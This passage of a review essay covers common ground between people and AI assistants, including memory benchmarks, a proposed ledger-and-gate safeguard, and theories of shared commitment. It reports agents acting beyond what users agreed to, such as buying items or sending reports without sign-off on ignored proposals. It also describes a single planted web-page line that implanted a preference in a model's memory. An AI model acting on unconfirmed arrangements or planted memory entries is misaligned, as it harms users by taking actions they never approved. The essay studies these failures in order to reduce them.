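All four models are small, fast versions, so stronger ones may do better. Reasoning helped much only when the model was also told which proposals the user had accepted. With the proposals alone, DeepSeek-Flash scored 0.04 without a reasoning step and 0.07 with one. When it was also given that information, it scored 0.43 without reasoning and 0.73 with it.

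### Where the agreement goes missing

To find out where things went wrong, Chen and colleagues checked whether a reader could still tell, from the stored entries and from the retrieved ones, if the user had agreed.

| System | Lost in writing | Lost in retrieving | Available, but the agent still got it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 0% | 0% | 71% |
| Mem0 | 28% | 35% | 20% |
| A-Mem | 5% | 55% | 20% |
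| MemOS | 12% | 24% | 47% |
| LangMem | 46% | 0% | 31% |

The figures are shares of each system's errors. In another 17 to 23 per cent of errors, the agent chose the wrong action and the evidence could not be recovered. For the whole history, the researchers left the last 11 per cent unresolved. The categories show where the evidence was lost, but not whether the agent would have used it.

LangMem's errors often began when it saved a memory. In one case, an assistant suggested choosing audiobooks read by their authors over ones read by celebrities, and the user replied by asking when their passport expired. LangMem stored the suggestion as the user's preference and added, as an example, a choice the user had never made. All four models later bought an audiobook on that basis without asking the user.

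A-Mem kept the whole exchange but often failed to find it. In another case, the assistant had offered to handle returns without checking first. When the user later asked about returning four scarves, A-Mem retrieved five entries, which included neither the offer nor the user's reply. The models then behaved the same way whether or not the user had accepted. Short replies such as "perfect, do that" share few words with a later request, so a search for similar entries easily misses them.

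The agents ignored relevant evidence even when they had the whole history. In one case, an assistant offered to send market reports to clients without sign-off, and the user asked about a basketball game instead of answering. When the user later mentioned that a client's report was drafted, all four models sent it without sign-off.

The problem is easier to see in two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, because their stored records are readable. When either agent stored a proposal the user had ignored, it recorded the proposal as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the agent and the model. OpenJarvis kept the limit in at most 11 per cent of the limited agreements it stored. Hermes still held the old version in 27 to 47 per cent of cases where the user had changed an arrangement.

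Memory also helped these agents. With Qwen, turning it on made Hermes 24 points less likely to ask for unnecessary confirmation, but also 14 points more likely to act on an ignored proposal. Memory made the agent more likely to act in general, and the agent had little ability to tell the two situations apart.

### A ledger and a gate

Chen and colleagues' remedy is the Grounding Layer, an addition that works with existing models and memory systems. It has three parts:

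1. A ledger lists each arrangement, who proposed it, its limits, and the words in the conversation that support the entry. Its status can be confirmed, limited, pending, revised or rejected. A language model updates the ledger after every session, and an assistant's proposal stays pending unless the user accepts it.
2. A gate checks every action that has consequences, such as sending a message. The model identifies the relevant entry, and fixed rules then decide whether the action may go ahead.
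3. If the gate lets the action through, a second check retrieves six related exchanges from the original conversation, in case the ledger missed something.

In the sales-pitch example, the ledger would list the proposal as pending. When the next pitch arrived and the agent tried to decline it, the gate would stop the message, and the agent would have to ask. If the gate blocks an agent twice in a row, the layer takes the tool away so that the agent has to reply to the user. If the gate fails, the original action goes ahead, which is risky for payments and other actions that are hard to undo.

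The researchers tested the layer with Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-Flash, using five kinds of memory. The layer raised sensitivity in all ten combinations, from 0.06–0.21 to 0.36–0.56. With LangMem, the share of cases where the agent acted on an ignored proposal or went beyond a limit fell from 0.30 to 0.09 for DeepSeek and from 0.44 to 0.08 for Qwen.

The ledger may be responsible for only part of this gain. For MemOS, the study separated the effect of the checks from that of the ledger:

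| What the agent had | DeepSeek-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| MemOS alone | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| MemOS, the checks and the original conversation | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| MemOS and the full Grounding Layer | 0.44 | 0.41 |

For Qwen, most of the improvement came from having to check before acting, and the further gain from the ledger could be due to chance. DeepSeek gained more from the ledger. There is a similar doubt about the experiment with Grice's maxims, because its agent also had to check before acting.

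Even with the layer, the agents got around half of the pairs wrong. The scoring was also strict. Two people who independently judged the right action agreed with the researchers in 88 per cent of cases, and most disagreements were about cases where an agent went ahead but told the user what it had assumed. As the example of the two Sams showed, this can be sensible when mistakes are easy to undo. Counting it as correct raised Hermes's sensitivity with Qwen from 0.21 to 0.37.

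### When the user simply carries on

Real users are rarely as clear as the ones in the benchmark. Chen and colleagues looked at 395 proposals that assistants had made in conversations from WildChat, the logs of ordinary chats used in the Rifts benchmark. A language model sorted the users' responses:

| Response | Share of proposals |
|---|---|
| carried on in a way that fitted the proposal, without saying yes | 41.3% |
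| neither acknowledged it nor built on it | 24.3% |
| changed it | 21.5% |
| accepted it outright | 7.3% |
| rejected it | 3.5% |
| accepted it with a limit | 2.0% |

The benchmark's main comparison, between outright acceptance and no response, leaves out the most common case, in which the user moves on to a next step without explicitly accepting. Suppose an assistant offers to register the user for in-person sessions from now on, and the user says "Email me the schedule and the address." By Clark and Schaefer's account, a fitting next step is good evidence that the user understood the offer. The reply also suggests that the user is happy for the assistant to register them this time, but it is little evidence that they agreed to it for future sessions.

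The memory systems treated such replies very differently. When LangMem kept one of these proposals, it stored it as a general preference 79 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for proposals the user had ignored. For Mem0 the figures were 22 and 10 per cent. A ledger could mark such an arrangement as accepted for that occasion only. To make it permanent, the assistant would have to ask "Shall I always do that?", which takes a few seconds and needs asking only once.

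### A true preference in the wrong place

Sometimes a memory is accurate and still holds but doesn't suit the occasion. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests this with 1,227 pairs of situations. The two situations in each pair have the same stored preference and the same request, but the preference should guide the answer in only one of them.

In one pair, the stored preference is for single-origin coffee brewed by hand and nothing else, and the user wants help choosing a drink at a market. The user's wristband has plenty of credit in the first situation, but only enough for coffee from the self-service urn in the second. Claude Opus 5 chose correctly both times from four prepared replies. When it had to write its own answer to the second situation, it told the user to skip the urn and get coffee at another shop later.

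That answer isn't absurd, and some coffee lovers would prefer it. The pattern was very consistent, though, across eight models that included GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.5 Flash:

| | Choosing a reply | Writing a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the model got both situations right | 23.6–66.4% | 3.6–18.3% |

When the models wrote their own replies, they applied the preference in both situations in 71 to 92 per cent of pairs. The rate was almost the same in pairs where a model had chosen both replies correctly, so the models could apparently recognise when a preference didn't fit but used it anyway. Neither a shorter list of memories nor a stricter instruction to separate whether a preference is true from whether it applies solved this.

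The scores for written replies may be too harsh. A language model judged the replies, and counted even implicit reliance on a preference as using it. Lu and colleagues also left out answers that covered both possibilities, such as one thing if the user is alone and another if they have company, although these could help someone whose plans are uncertain. These exclusions and judgements could change the exact rates, but they would have to be very wrong to explain a gap this large.

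A stored preference for short answers can also lead models to leave out critical information. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) found this effect when it tested models in 100 scenarios, mostly without any sign in the answers that something was missing. The preference did not have to come from the user. In one condition, a single line in a web page planted it in the model's memory. The tested versions of Gemini and DeepSeek acted on the planted line almost every time, while Haiku, a small Claude model, ignored it. If each memory entry recorded its source, it would at least be possible to tell a user's request from a sentence on a website.

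### Changes that nobody announces

Arrangements and preferences also go out of date. When a user in Chen and colleagues' benchmark explicitly replaced one arrangement with another, agents with the whole history followed the new one 74 per cent of the time. Agents with one of the four memory systems did so 40 to 59 per cent of the time, depending on the system.

People often don't announce that their earlier requests are out of date. If someone who used to ask for restaurants near the office mentions a new job in another city, a friend would stop suggesting the old places. Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened Since* (2026) reports on a paper that tested this with nine models and 27,720 items. The figures are second-hand and an AI model wrote the article, so they deserve some caution.

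According to Barlark, the models were almost perfect when users said outright that a preference had changed. When an event only implied the change, the models were right between 2.2 and 13.3 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for people. The models scored significantly below chance, so they must have favoured a wrong answer, presumably the old preference.

Losing track of information in a long text did not explain the problem, and giving the models more time to reason did not solve it. Some models correctly worked out in their reasoning what the event meant for the user, but they were no more likely to act on it than the models that hadn't. This fits *PairPref*, where models recognised the right reply but wrote a different one.

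Presenting the same material as an ordinary conversation instead of a test raised accuracy by 52 points. The low scores may therefore reflect how models behave in tests as much as what they would do for a real user. But in the conversational version, the models began to override preferences that users had stated explicitly, so a system tuned to notice every hint could annoy users as much as one that notices none.

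The Grounding Layer would probably not catch an implied change. If the user has agreed that the assistant should book the 7.40 train every Monday, the ledger lists the arrangement as confirmed. If the user then mentions a new job without explicitly changing the arrangement, the gate would still allow the next booking. The ledger would be more useful if it also stored the reason, such as "to get to the Monday meeting in Leeds". In Cohen and Levesque's theory, partners are released from a joint commitment once they both believe that the reason for it has gone. With the reason stored, the program could detect that the new job might have removed it. It still shouldn't cancel the train on its own, because the user may have kept the Monday meeting, but it could ask before the next booking, when a wrong guess would first cost money.

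## Can a person and a machine have common ground at all?

When an assistant asks whether its user still needs the 7.40 train, it behaves as though they share an arrangement, but it may only be a program that stores a record and generates a question. The formal definitions of common ground all require each partner to have information about the other. Theorists disagree about whether a machine can meet that requirement and whether it needs to.

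### Talking to a character

In *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, Clark and Fischer (2022) argue that people talking to a robot are pretending, and they compare the robot with a ventriloquist's dummy. Someone who chats with a dummy replies to the character it represents while knowing that the ventriloquist supplies the voice. People talking to a robot also respond to a character, and they can stop at any moment and see a machine instead. In one recording, a robot says "Cheers!" in English to three Danes. One of them answers "Cheers" and lifts her glass, although the robot has no arms. Then she turns to a companion and speaks Danish, which would be rude if the robot were a person.

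The account explains some answers that otherwise look confused. In a study by Kahn and colleagues, 90 children and teenagers spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. Afterwards, 60 per cent said it had feelings, and 89 per cent said a person could sell it. On Clark and Fischer's reading, the question about feelings was about the character and the question about selling was about the machine.

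An older theory, by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, holds that people automatically respond to computers socially. Clark and Fischer object that many people don't. Nearly all of Robovie's visitors (97 per cent) returned its greeting, but only 78 per cent of people did so with a robot in a Danish concert hall, and 40 per cent with a talking wheelchair in a laboratory. The robots, places and people all differed, so these figures can't explain why the response varied.

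Clark extends the idea to chatbots and thinks the pretence gives people little to build on. A chatbot has no childhood, home town or hobbies, which limits the personal common ground it can establish. It also belongs to no community except the speakers of whatever language it uses. A nuclear physicist talking to one will wonder whether they can mention leptons without explaining them.

The point about communities seems to be the stronger of the two. People can predict what a stranger knows from their profession better than they can predict a chatbot's next answer from a good one about leptons, so they have to test the chatbot topic by topic. An assistant's lack of a childhood matters less for joint work, because a good record of the bookcase contains the entries that the work depends on.

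Pretence also explains less about people who don't play along. A user who types "I meant JavaScript, not Python" is repairing a misunderstanding, and nothing in the message suggests they are imagining a character.

### What grows during the conversation

The linguist Istvan Kecskes instead divides common ground into core common ground, the fairly stable knowledge that people bring to a conversation, and emergent common ground, which they work out while talking. Kecskes also thinks people start out egocentric, relying on their own past experience because it takes the least effort, and only later adapt to their partner.

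In *Seeking common ground with a conversational chatbot*, Dombi, Sydorenko and Timpe-Laughlin (2025) studied 32 Hungarian university students who chatted in English with Meta's BlenderBot on three consecutive days. The 96 conversations contained 3,508 utterances.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average turns per conversation | 30.2 | 37.4 | 38.8 |
| Students who opened with a greeting and nothing else | 20 | 16 | 12 |
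| Students who opened by referring to an earlier day | none | 9 | 8 |
| Students who left without a goodbye | 25 | 22 | 21 |

Dombi and colleagues conclude that the students learned what the chatbot, BlenderBot, could do and adjusted to it. Conversations went well when students expected it to know facts and manage small talk, and badly when they relied on hints. One student asked whether the cat had got its tongue, and BlenderBot replied that it was very angry with its cat. Another student, who had learned earlier that it disliked snakes, mentioned this, and it replied that it loved snakes and kept several. The student tried twice more to get a consistent answer and then quit.

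The study documents a change only in the students, but emergent common ground requires a change in both partners. The student who remembered the snakes believed they had become part of the common ground, but the chatbot had not added them. The study also had no comparison group that met a new partner each day, so the students might have written more on the second day only because they were used to the task. It didn't ask them what they thought of the chatbot, and BlenderBot is far weaker than current systems.

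The table also fits the pretence account rather well. On the first day, 31 of the 32 students greeted the chatbot, but only seven said goodbye. Students had to type a command to end the conversation, and some may have felt this was enough of a goodbye.

### Words without facts

Worden (2026) argues in *AI and World Models* that language models only appear to have common ground. Suppose one person says "He'll come", meaning Fred, and another answers "We'll set off then". "Then" means the time of Fred's arrival, because that is the most prominent time that both have in mind. For Worden, common ground consists of such shared facts, which stay the same until somebody has a reason to change them. A language model has learned patterns of words from people who did share facts, so its replies look as if they rest on common ground. But it can switch from one version of the facts to another in the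 middle of a reply if the words still sound acceptable. People assume the common ground is there because they readily attribute a mind to anything that can converse.

This describes BlenderBot and its snakes well, but it needs more support as a claim about every language model. Worden cites hallucinations (confident false statements) and says, without reporting a test, that a language model cannot finish a legal game of chess. Failures like these vary from model to model and can become rarer, so they can't show what all language models must lack.

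Worden also argues, without relying on failures, that nobody can prove a network will keep a fact stable, because nobody has a theory of how its billions of connection weights work. If a calculator looked up answers in an enormous table of unknown origin, passing 120 tests would show only that 120 entries were right. Ordinary calculators deserve more trust because engineers have a theory of how they multiply. But nobody has such a theory of a brain's connections either, and people have common ground. The argument is about what engineers can certify, which is a reasonable concern with an assistant that spends money. It leaves open whether the common ground exists.

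Worden does not think that machines in general are incapable of common ground. The paper proposes a separate module, written as conventional software, that would sit between the user and the language model, keep the shared facts and block replies that conflict with them. The Grounding Layer is a more modest design along these lines, with a ledger and fixed rules for when an action may go ahead. But a language model writes that ledger, so Worden would presumably not trust it.

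### If it works like common ground

On a functional view, a system has what common ground requires if it stores shared information, uses it and repairs it when something goes wrong, regardless of what the system is made of or whether it has experiences. This view borrows from a position about belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on common ground, some philosophers take beliefs to be functional states, defined by what they do, or dispositions to behave in certain ways. Stalnaker's notion of acceptance makes the view even easier to extend to machines, because a partner can accept something without believing it. However, Stalnaker had people in mind and might not welcome the extension.

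Under this view, experiments can test Worden's distinction between facts and patterns of words. If a model is told that the blue block weighs 10 grams, uses that weight to answer a differently worded question an hour later, and drops it when somebody reweighs the block and gets a different result, then the pattern functions as a fact.

One objection is that a shared spreadsheet stores information for two colleagues, returns it on request and can reject an impossible entry, yet nobody would say that they have common ground with it. A defender can answer that the spreadsheet doesn't distinguish what one colleague proposed from what the other accepted, and never asks about an entry that looks wrong. That answer is fair, but it makes common ground a matter of degree, with spreadsheets near the bottom and people higher up. It is also a demanding test for current assistants. In the experiments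 on ignored proposals, agents stored a great deal but couldn't reliably tell an agreement from a suggestion, the ability that is supposed to separate them from a spreadsheet.

### Holding a machine to its word

All these positions are about what goes on inside the partners, or what people imagine goes on there. Bart Geurts, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, argued in 2019 that speaking creates commitments between people, and that common ground consists of these commitments. *Intention and commitment in speech acts* (Harris, 2019) contrasts this with the more traditional view that speaking is acting on an intention to affect the hearer.

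Suppose Fred tells Barney that he saw a squirrel on the roof. Fred is now committed to Barney to the truth of this claim, *p*, which we can write as C(Fred, Barney, *p*). If Barney takes Fred's word for it, C(Barney, Fred, *p*) also holds, and *p* is common ground. If Barney replies that he has never seen a squirrel in the neighbourhood, he accepts that Fred has made the claim but does not commit himself to it.

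Geurts adds that nobody can be committed to someone who doesn't accept the commitment. If Fred promises to mow the lawn and Wilma says that he must be joking, she can't hold him to it later. Acceptance is itself a commitment, so each one brings another:

1. C(Fred, Barney, *p*)
2. C(Barney, Fred, line 1)
3. C(Fred, Barney, line 2)

and so on without end. Unlike an endless series of beliefs, this one is harmless, because people can be bound by things they have never thought about. Someone who signs a contract is bound by the clauses they skipped.

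For a machine, the question then becomes whether anyone can hold it to what it says, rather than whether it believes anything. The encyclopedia entry distinguishes commitments about what a speaker may go on to say from commitments about what they will do. A machine can behave as the first kind requires. If a user points out that it recommended the 60 mm screws an hour ago, it can defend or withdraw the advice. BlenderBot could not do this, which is a good part of why the students gave up.

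Commitments to act are harder, since people who are held to a promise normally have something to lose by breaking it. Clark and Fischer offer a way around this. A customer cheated by a bakery's clerk will blame the clerk but hold the bakery legally responsible. People seem to see robots similarly. If a robot dents someone's car, the car's owner will seek damages from whoever is responsible for the robot. An assistant's promise to book the 7.40 would then be a promise by the company behind it. That works only if the company accepts the promise as its own, and its terms of use may say that it does not stand behind what its assistant agrees to, which would leave the user with a promise that binds nobody.

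The person must also take on commitments, and it is not clear what a person could owe an assistant. The Danish woman evidently felt that she owed the robot no politeness. Still, a user who says "Yes, the 60s" has made a commitment, even if it is unclear to whom, and cannot fairly complain about getting the wrong screws when the 60s arrive.

### How well people manage

In several of these arguments, the standard for machines is a partner who keeps track of what the two share and interprets the other accordingly. Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000), in *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, tested whether people do this. A director and a listener sat on either side of an upright grid with 16 slots, and the director told the listener which objects to move. The director was secretly working for the researchers and followed a script. Some slots were closed on the director's side, so only the listener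 could see the objects in them.

In one arrangement, the listener saw three candles, the smallest of which was in a closed slot. When the director asked for "the small candle", the director could only mean the smaller of the two candles that both people could see. A camera tracked the listener's eyes. For comparison, the same slot sometimes held an object that didn't fit the request, such as a toy monkey. In the second experiment, the listeners put the objects into the closed slots themselves, so they almost certainly knew what the director couldn't see.

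| | Experiment 1 (20 listeners) | Experiment 2 (40 listeners) |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking at the closed slot when its object fitted the words | 0.42 s | 0.45 s |
| Time spent looking at it when its object didn't fit | 0.18 s | 0.11 s |
| Average delay in settling on the right object | 1.4 s | 1.8 s |
| Trials in which listeners reached for the hidden object | 23% | 20% |
| Trials in which they actually took hold of it | 17% | 15% |

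A few very slow trials inflate the average delays. Measured by medians, the delay was 0.7 seconds in both experiments. Listeners reached for the hidden object only once in all the comparison trials. Keysar and colleagues conclude that people sometimes interpret words from their own point of view, then use common ground to correct the result.

The hidden candle was a hard test because it was the smallest of the three, so it fitted "the small candle" better than the right answer did. Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell (2003), in *The effects of common ground and perspective on domains of referential interpretation*, also tracked listeners' eyes as they followed a confederate's instructions, but made the object that only the listener knew about identical to the shared one. The hidden object still interfered, but listeners were always more likely to look at the shared one, which suggests that they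 were already using common ground as they interpreted the words. In a second experiment, the experimenter gave an object the wrong name in front of the speaker, who then repeated it. Listeners used the speaker's mistaken belief to work out sooner which object the speaker meant.

The two sets of results are closer than the dispute about them suggests. Keysar and colleagues allowed that common ground might make people less likely to consider a hidden object without stopping them from considering it, and Hanna and colleagues found roughly that. Listeners in Keysar's second experiment also looked more at shared objects than at hidden ones in the five seconds before the instruction.

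People seem to cope less well when their partner's picture of the scene differs from their own than when it is only less complete. In *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real-time language comprehension* (Barr, Sirniö and colleagues, 2025), a speaker studied a screen, turned away and then described one of the images on it. One image changed while the speaker was looking away. If a screen shows only one pair of images that differ in size, such as a large A and a small A, a listener who hears "the large" can identify the target before hearing the noun. With two such pairs, the listener has to wait for the noun.

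Listeners found the target early only when both the old screen and the new one allowed it. In the first experiment, when only one of them did, listeners were even slower than when both required them to wait. This doesn't fit well with a theory that people blend the two points of view, which predicts a speed in between. Barr and colleagues suggest that people either stop drawing such inferences when views conflict or can't keep two incompatible views in mind at once.

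### How full must a model of the partner be?

Keysar's listeners considered objects that they had just hidden from the director themselves, yet they still had common ground with the director. So an assistant's occasional lapses don't show that it has no common ground with its user. The assistant also doesn't need to reason through many levels of belief about belief. Rakoczy and Behne (2019), in *Commitment sharing as crucial step toward a developmentally plausible speech act theory?*, point out that young children start to communicate although they don't seem capable of such reasoning.

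A fairly small record may be enough to keep track of what a partner knows. Each of Keysar's grids had 16 slots, two to four of them hidden from the director. A program can represent the director's view with its own copy of the grid and a list of the exceptions. Where the partner has a mistaken belief, as with the missing screw in the bookcase frame, the exception has to include what the partner believes instead. Such conflicts troubled Barr's listeners, but a program can easily store both versions.

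A program can't safely copy the human habit of acting on one's own view and correcting it later. Keysar and colleagues suggest that the habit is useful because it saves effort and a partner usually catches the mistakes. In their experiment, the director sat across the table and could catch them. An assistant that reorders screws at three in the morning has nobody there to do that, so it should check its list of exceptions before it acts, even though people often check afterwards.

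### What each position predicts

The positions are partly compatible. Someone could think that people are pretending when they greet an assistant and that the assistant still stores and repairs shared information. But each position leads to at least one expectation that the others don't.

| Position | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretence | people drop in and out of treating a system as a partner, however well it works | people treat a very capable assistant as a partner throughout, with no sign of switching |
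| Core and emergent common ground | a user who changes to a new system has to adapt again, even if it has the whole history | what users learned from the old system carries over completely |
| No facts | more training never makes a language model dependable, and a conventionally programmed record does | a model without such a record keeps agreements as dependably as people do |
| Functional | once a system stores, uses and repairs shared information as well as a person, nothing is missing | people work worse with an equally good partner only because they think it is a machine |
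| Commitment | without anyone to answer for an assistant's agreements, users share none with it, however good its memory | users who know that nobody answers for it still treat a broken agreement as a broken promise and not as a fault |

Some existing evidence is relevant to the functional row. Dombi and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Holly Branigan and others, in which people assumed that computers presented as older could do less than those presented as newer. If users simplify what they say to a machine because of what they expect of it, part of the gap between human and machine partners comes from the user, and a better memory in the machine would not close that part.
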